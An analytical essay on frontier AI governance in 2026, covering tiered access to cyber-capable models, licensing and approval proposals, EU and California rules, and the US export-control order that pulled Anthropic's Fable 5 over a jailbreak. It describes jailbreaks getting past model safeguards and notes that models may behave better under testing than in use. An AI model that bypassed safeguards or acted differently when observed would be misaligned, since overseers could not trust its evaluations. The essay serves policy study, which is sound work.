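OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders became part of Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity initiative. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the programme's three levels of access in May 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. A few organisations could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised attacks on their own systems.

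CyberScoop described the structure as a deliberate effort to match access to the models' risk. In August OpenAI renamed the two restricted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced a new model for Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

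Blue access removes the filters around the model, but this made almost no difference on these requests because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a separate model for people who test defences by attacking them. The most important safety decision is therefore who gets Red access. Applicants must verify their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring, and since September individual users have needed a physical security key to log in.

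Anthropic's system has become more like OpenAI's. In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members to the highest level of its own verification programme. Individuals can join the lowest level with a passport or other identity document. The rules for the middle level favour established companies. A firm that tests clients' security can apply with one credential, such as full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. According to Anthropic, a smaller firm without such a credential must show a year's business registration, public information about its services, at least two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

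### A private gatekeeper's problems

A handful of unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the companies Anthropic had admitted probably had access.

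A calculation supports him. If each of 2,000 people independently has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, and it rises as more people are given access. But a leaked login does much less lasting damage than stolen weights, because the company can close the account.

Stolen weights are a greater danger, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that Project Glasswing had made them more worth stealing. It also objected that the project centralised power, quoting the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held powerful, undisclosed ways into almost every well-known piece of software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Outsiders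 could not easily tell whether Anthropic had refused a company because of the company's security, its size or a shortage of computing power.

Some people also doubted Anthropic's motive. Sam Altman called its promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", but he was chief executive of its main competitor, OpenAI. Simon Willison, an independent programmer with no such stake, thought the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). By the summer he was arguing that unequal access to models was making it harder for people to secure their software.

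These two judgements are compatible if the restriction is short. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such capabilities, about a thousand times as many as it had given access by June. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to large-scale work of this kind.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and a critic of the industry, proposed an agency like the FDA to review AI products before they are deployed on a large scale. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

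The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The framework did not define "sophisticated" beyond giving GPT-4 as an example, and it never became law.

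*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, argued more fully for government action. They identified three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and models can spread quickly through publication or theft. They recommended safety standards, along with ways for regulators to see what developers are doing and to enforce the standards. Licensing was one enforcement option, which they thought might be justified for the most capable models, but they warned that it could slow innovation and favour large companies.

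### Three licences for one model

Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how licences could cover a model's whole life in Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. He used OpenAI and its partner Microsoft as an example:

1. Microsoft applies for a licence for the data centre where OpenAI wants to train a model. The conditions could require secure buildings and hardware, so that nobody can steal the model.
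2. OpenAI applies for a licence to train the model in that data centre. It would have to limit which employees can reach the weights, guard against insiders and test the model for dangerous abilities at regular intervals.
3. Once training is finished, OpenAI applies for a licence to offer the model to customers. It must show that the model behaves safely and that it has dealt with any problems the tests revealed.
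4. After release, OpenAI monitors requests and answers, reports new dangers and keeps testing. These duties are conditions of the third licence.

Smith also considered a single licence for the whole process, and a licence required only for release, with conditions on the earlier training. The release licence is simpler, but a foreign government could steal a model from a badly protected data centre before officials had seen any application.

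He compared three options for the licensing authority: the Commerce Department, which already handled chip exports; the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and supercomputers; and a new agency. Any of them would need more AI experts than the government had. He thought speed might matter most. Mythos 5, for example, followed Mythos Preview by only about two months.

### Does drug approval fit AI?

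In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, asked whether AI meets the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs. An agency's power to refuse a product gives companies a reason to run more tests, and those tests usually cost far more than the official decision.

Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so officials can use results from one group of patients to judge how the drug may affect the next. An AI model, however, can change after approval. Customers can retrain it or connect it to other software, and either may give it abilities it lacked in the tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask which of these changes should count as a new product. The agency would face an impossible number of applications if they all did, but a dangerous version could escape review if none did.

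Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, and the maker may then carry out those changes without applying again. An AI agency could treat a developer's own updates the same way, but it would still have to decide how to handle changes made by customers, and it could not supervise changes to published weights.

The worst harm may also come before release. A drug that fails its trials is usually not sold, but someone who steals an unreleased model can run it. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI prototype was among the models involved in a breach of another company in July 2026.

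Smith's first two licences address this problem. Drug law offers a precedent, because it regulates human trials as well as sales. But a model does not yet exist when a company applies to train it. Officials can assess the building, the security and the company's plans, but they can't learn what the model can do until it is tested during training.

Carpenter's most difficult objection concerns the tests themselves. He used a basic model from insurance, in which the total harm up to time t is

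X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. If the two are independent, the expected total is the average number of events multiplied by their average cost. A drug that causes 20 cases of liver damage a year, at $100,000 each, has an expected cost of $2 million. Doctors have studied liver damage for decades, so officials know what to count and roughly what it costs. For AI, testers can count how often a model gives forbidden help, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the cost of the rare worst case.

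Past harms may also be a poor guide. Carpenter and Ezell note that before 2008, financial regulators tested institutions against imagined crises, but none of these included a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Carpenter suggested that experts write detailed scenarios of harms that have not yet happened, much as armed forces use war games, but said officials should not impose the strictest possible rule merely because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

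Finally, a regulator must be able to find out who is training models and whether they run the required tests. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish required studies after it approves a drug. By 2013 companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies required for drugs approved in 2008. AI may be easier to monitor in one respect, because the largest training runs need so much computing power that data centre operators can notice them and only a few companies can afford them.

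Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but they proposed learning first from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, as the United States did with drugs before 1938. They acknowledged that a catastrophe might happen while officials were still learning. The lack of trusted measurements seems the most serious of these obstacles. Adding licences at earlier stages deals with the timing of harm, but officials still need a way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one at every stage.

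### Would licences be enforceable, and whom would they favour?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected licensing altogether in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They argued that the cost of building a capable model was falling so fast that governments could not keep track of everyone able to build one. Better training methods make this a serious problem for any fixed threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 32 months, one-sixteenth as many.

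Supporters of licensing can reply that they mainly want to control the newest abilities, which still require enormous data centres. A licence would delay the spread of a dangerous ability, as Glasswing was meant to do, but not prevent it. The delay is useful if people spend it repairing software or preparing other defences, but much less useful if foreign developers ignore the rule and publish similar models within months.

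Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. If most applications relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued instead for making society more resilient, for example through better cybersecurity, so that safety would not depend on keeping models from people who might misuse them.

One reply is that the cost of training has left only a few companies at the frontier, and a law could exempt everyone else. Glasswing also showed that companies can accumulate power over access without a licensing law. A public authority can at least be required to publish its criteria and hear appeals. Neither point helps developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot monitor every user. For them, a licence with Smith's monitoring conditions would amount to a ban on publishing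 the most capable models.

Others suspected that the largest companies wanted licences to keep out competitors. Altman's proposal gave grounds for this suspicion, and Microsoft had proposed licences for both advanced models and data centres in May 2023. Anderljung's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Smith warned that complicated rules could protect a handful of powerful companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams more easily than newcomers can.

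The companies' later behaviour fits this theory badly. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". A company that expected licences to protect its profits would probably have kept asking for them. But a licensing agency would still depend on the industry for much of its technical knowledge, whatever the companies thought of the law. Public funding for the agency's own experts and computers would reduce that dependence, as would publishing tests for outsiders to criticise.

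### Duties without permission

The European Union and California both regulate AI developers without requiring them to get permission before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Smith's licences (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
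| Which models? | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those presumed to pose "systemic risk" because training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier models, as lawmakers define them |
| What must the developer do first? | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Obtain a licence for each stage |
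| If the authority is silent? | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | No training or release |
| Can the authority stop a model already in use? | Yes | The law gives no such power | Yes, by withdrawing the licence |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Left to lawmakers |

Both laws also cover some risks that arise before release. An EU developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found from using their models internally.

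The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules require a check against the law's standards before sale, which Carpenter and Ezell cite as a control on market entry that differs from drug approval. The company usually does the check itself.

China requires something closer to a licence. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, so it also serves as censorship.

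The EU can restrict a model after its release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. If the evaluation gives serious and substantiated grounds for concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that do not comply.

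Such an order could take effect within hours for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can stop the company from distributing them further but cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

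## June 2026: the export control order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used an export control to take two Anthropic models off the market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI.

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking and other cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

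Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, secured this approach because he thought licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

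The disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and section 5 of the order preserves every power that agencies already held by law. The Commerce Department's export powers come from Congress, so the order did not change them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agencies had until 1 August to set up the review, so no framework existed when Anthropic released its new models a week after the order.

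### Three letters from the Commerce Secretary

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department had sent Nvidia the same kind of letter in 2022. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence, until further notice, to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

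The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That night it switched off both models for all customers and left its other models running.

Lutnick sent two more letters. In the first, dated 26 June, he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

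He withdrew the rest of the requirement on 30 June.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to everyone | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign persons and for use abroad. Anthropic switches it off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for the listed US organisations |
| 30 June | No licence needed. Customers regain access on 1 July | No licence needed. Anthropic is still discussing wider access with the government |

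According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic when he withdrew the requirement: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", but set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane's lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order, so the firm is not neutral, but its account of the terms matches DW's report, which was based on a copy of the letter.

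### Why a rule about nationality shut the models down worldwide

Under Lutnick's order, Anthropic needed a licence to serve anyone outside the United States or any "foreign person" inside it.

Reports differ on whom the order covered. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) described it as covering Anthropic's "non-citizen staff". But according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick used a term that the export regulations define to exclude both citizens and lawful residents. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), also reads the rules as exempting lawful permanent residents. An Anthropic engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable in California, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not. An American citizen in Paris would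 also have needed a licence, because the order covered every destination abroad.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An IP address shows roughly where users are but not their citizenship. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

Asking users to declare their status would have been risky for Anthropic. If 1,000 out of a million users gave a false answer, Anthropic would have been serving those 1,000 people without the licence it needed, and the government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent. Nvidia could comply with its 2022 letter by withholding shipments from known buyers in two countries, whereas Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

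The government may not have minded the wider effect. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which could take a few weeks.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, as HSF Kramer points out. With that data, it might be able to keep serving Americans if the government issued a similar order, but people would have to prove their nationality to use an ordinary commercial product.

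### How serious was the failure?

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much it mattered.

According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government used export control as a last resort. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military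 intelligence*. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, Semafor reported.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The company had seen it reveal a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before its release, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

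On 30 June, Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. The first statement did not mention this. But Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. If so, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence officers would not have denied them anything in Amazon's report.

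More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The company reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Most of the published technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. But its claims are specific, and Amazon took part in reviewing the evidence. The government has published no technical findings of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

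The published evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, but officials may still have been right to worry. They knew that Fable had the abilities of Mythos, that only safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and that somebody had got past part of those safeguards within days of the launch. The order seems excessive given what Amazon's researchers obtained, but someone concerned about what the next jailbreak might release could reasonably want a pause. Anthropic itself expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

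The industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The measure would rate jailbreaks on how much they add to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily people can find them. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

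Personal and political hostility makes the motive for the order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove bad faith, but a published standard would have made bad faith easier to rule out.

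### Is using a model on an American server an export?

To defend the order in court, the government would have had to show that it had the power to issue such a letter, that the models were controlled items, and that letting someone use them counted as an export.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of them from section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the section 1758 power before. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether officials had carried out the consultation and public notice that the section normally requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said there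 had been no review by other departments and that the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter.

The other power is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Canada as easily as in China. That is a good reason to extend the licence requirement beyond the listed countries, but a weaker reason to cut off every foreign bank and hospital.

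Whether a model is a controlled item depends on the meaning of "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Model weights fit this definition best, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, would have controlled them. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, but he named no controlled product that they were needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations list "models" as a form of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, when it could not have meant a system like Claude.

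The hardest thing for the government to show is that an export takes place. Someone who uses Fable sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text in return, while the weights stay where they are. For a foreigner inside the United States, the government must rely on the deemed export rule, which applies only if somebody "releases" technology or source code to that person. The *Harvard Law Review* essay cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Customers never see Fable's weights, architecture or source code.

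The department had also treated cloud computing as a service that its rules did not cover. In three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that using software over a network was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

According to both Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay, giving access to employees who work directly with the weights probably does count as a release. The order's legal basis was therefore firmest for a few of Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein warned that the order could shut out the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

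One of the government's two better arguments for covering customers is that a rival with access to a model can eventually gain much of its ability through distillation. But ordinary software poses a similar problem. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code, the form a computer runs, to something like the source code, yet under the existing rules, giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export.

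Rozenshtein suggested the other argument, which is about the model's answers instead of the model. If Fable tells a user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly released it. This avoids the difficulty with the weights, but it covers only dangerous answers, and most people ask for help with things like letters and spreadsheets. To justify a ban on all use this way, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

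The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exemption for widely distributed software. This defence seems weaker, because Anthropic had given many people access to the software but had never given the public a copy.

The law as it stood in June probably did not cover ordinary customers. The strongest argument that it did concerns the models' answers, but an order based on that argument would mainly have required Anthropic to keep certain answers from foreigners, which was already the purpose of the safeguards.

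### A bill to control remote access

In January 2026 the House had passed, by 369 votes to 22, a bill that would fill much of this gap (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for "remote access" as well as for exports. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

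The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, said the law did not "explicitly" cover such access. Mayer Brown saw the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked the power. The bill is useful but inconclusive evidence, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what a 2018 law means, and most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting chips.

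If the bill had been law in June, the government would have had a much stronger case. Its definition covers a foreign student in Ohio who uses a server in Virginia, as well as someone in Shanghai. A co-sponsor told the House that the bill was about people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text covers any foreign person. The government would still have had to show that the model was a controlled item. The bill was with the Senate Banking Committee in August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*).

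### A lawsuit without a ruling

One of Anthropic's customers, though not Anthropic itself, sued on 23 June. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also cited another statute, which bars the President from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials". That limit would have mattered mainly if the government had switched to those powers, since Lutnick had not relied on them. To win on its main claim, Legion had to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers, which the textile company Changji Esquel had failed to do. Legion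 had a better case than Esquel, given the department's own opinions on cloud services.

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided the question. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended in much the same way. A short emergency restriction is especially hard to test in court, since the government can lift it before a judge rules and impose it again later.

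### How an export control changed a filter

Access was restored through Lutnick's second and third letters, not through licences for particular foreigners. In the meantime, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to filter requests. The company said the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects anything that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker, and it can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

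The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The order formally restricted who could use the product, but it ended up changing the product for everyone, American or foreign, much as a design rule would have.

Under an actual design rule, the government would have published the level of protection it wanted and applied it to every developer. Fable would normally have stayed on sale while officials tried to prove that it fell short. Under the export control, Fable was off the market until Anthropic satisfied officials, who had published no standard, while competing models that could produce the same results remained on sale. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a direct approach, because the European Commission must evaluate a model before it can order the developer to reduce a systemic risk.

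The export control had advantages for the government. Federal law set no standard for a model's safeguards, and writing one would have taken months or years. The letter took effect the same evening, and within 18 days the government had a new filter and a set of promises. Anthropic also agreed to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. A design rule about jailbreaks probably would not have produced all of these results.

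The order also hurt defenders, because Glasswing's partners had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies complained about their new dependence on decisions made in Washington.

The two sides disagreed more about how the government should use the power than about whether it should have it. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

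Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the review was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. That release came on the same day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos.

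## June to October 2026: government approval of AI releases under an unpublished framework

Two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models by letter, OpenAI held back its newest model at officials' request, without being ordered to.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies.

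OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited the preview at the government's request. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

Axios's source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws but did not turn them into a complete working attack, and OpenAI rated it below its "critical" level of cyber risk.

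It is less certain how closely officials controlled the list of customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. According to a CNN story carried by Hiru News, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) added that the company had expected a staggered release but not approval of each customer. These reports may all come from the same few people. Still, on the same day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let customers return to Mythos 5 through a list of approved organisations, so officials were willing to work this way.

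### A green light that nobody gave

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given it the "green light" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

A White House official, whom Axios also did not name, rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone choose when and how widely to release a model. The official cited President Trump's order of 2 June, which disclaims mandatory licensing.

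OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not describe the changes, so other developers could not learn from the episode what officials would want from their own models.

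### Who picks the first users?

On 17 July CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let the government decide which companies could use new models early, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would need government approval before bringing partners into a launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the report relied on two unnamed people. Quartz (2026) reported that a White House official again replied that any involvement was voluntary and that the companies made the decisions.

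Published documents establish that the government helps choose some early users, but only unnamed sources have said that it makes the final decision. Trump's June order, as quoted in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, told agencies to let developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". Anthropic's published terms for Mythos also provide for joint review with the government at the highest level of access.

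### The August framework

On 4 August, White House staff briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others on the finished framework for reviewing models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The fullest account of the framework's contents, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), relies on other press reports and on people familiar with the discussions.

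| | What the June order establishes | What unnamed sources added |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A model's cyber capabilities, on a classified test | The model must be closed, state of the art and a national security risk, but the last two terms lack clear definitions |
| Who decides? | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count | Officials from across the administration run the review |
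| If the authority is silent? | The company may release the model | Nothing different |
| Who proves what? | No burden of proof | Companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible |
| How long does it last? | Up to 30 days of government access | The same |
| Public criteria and reasons? | The test may be classified | The White House does not plan to publish the framework |
| Appeal? | Formally, there is no refusal to appeal against | No procedure described |
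| Withdrawal? | Agencies keep their existing powers, including export control | No separate power described |

Officials would reportedly hold submitted models in high-security environments and log all access to them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". "Employees" could equally mean government staff or the developer's own, though Nolan takes it to mean the developer's. If Nolan is right, the review would also restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, a use that most proposals for regulating AI have neglected.

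The framework leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict these models after release. Their developers avoid a delay of up to a month, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

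By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). On 29 September Trump instead published a separate accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls and independent audits, commitments described as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is voluntary and does not replace the framework.

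The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

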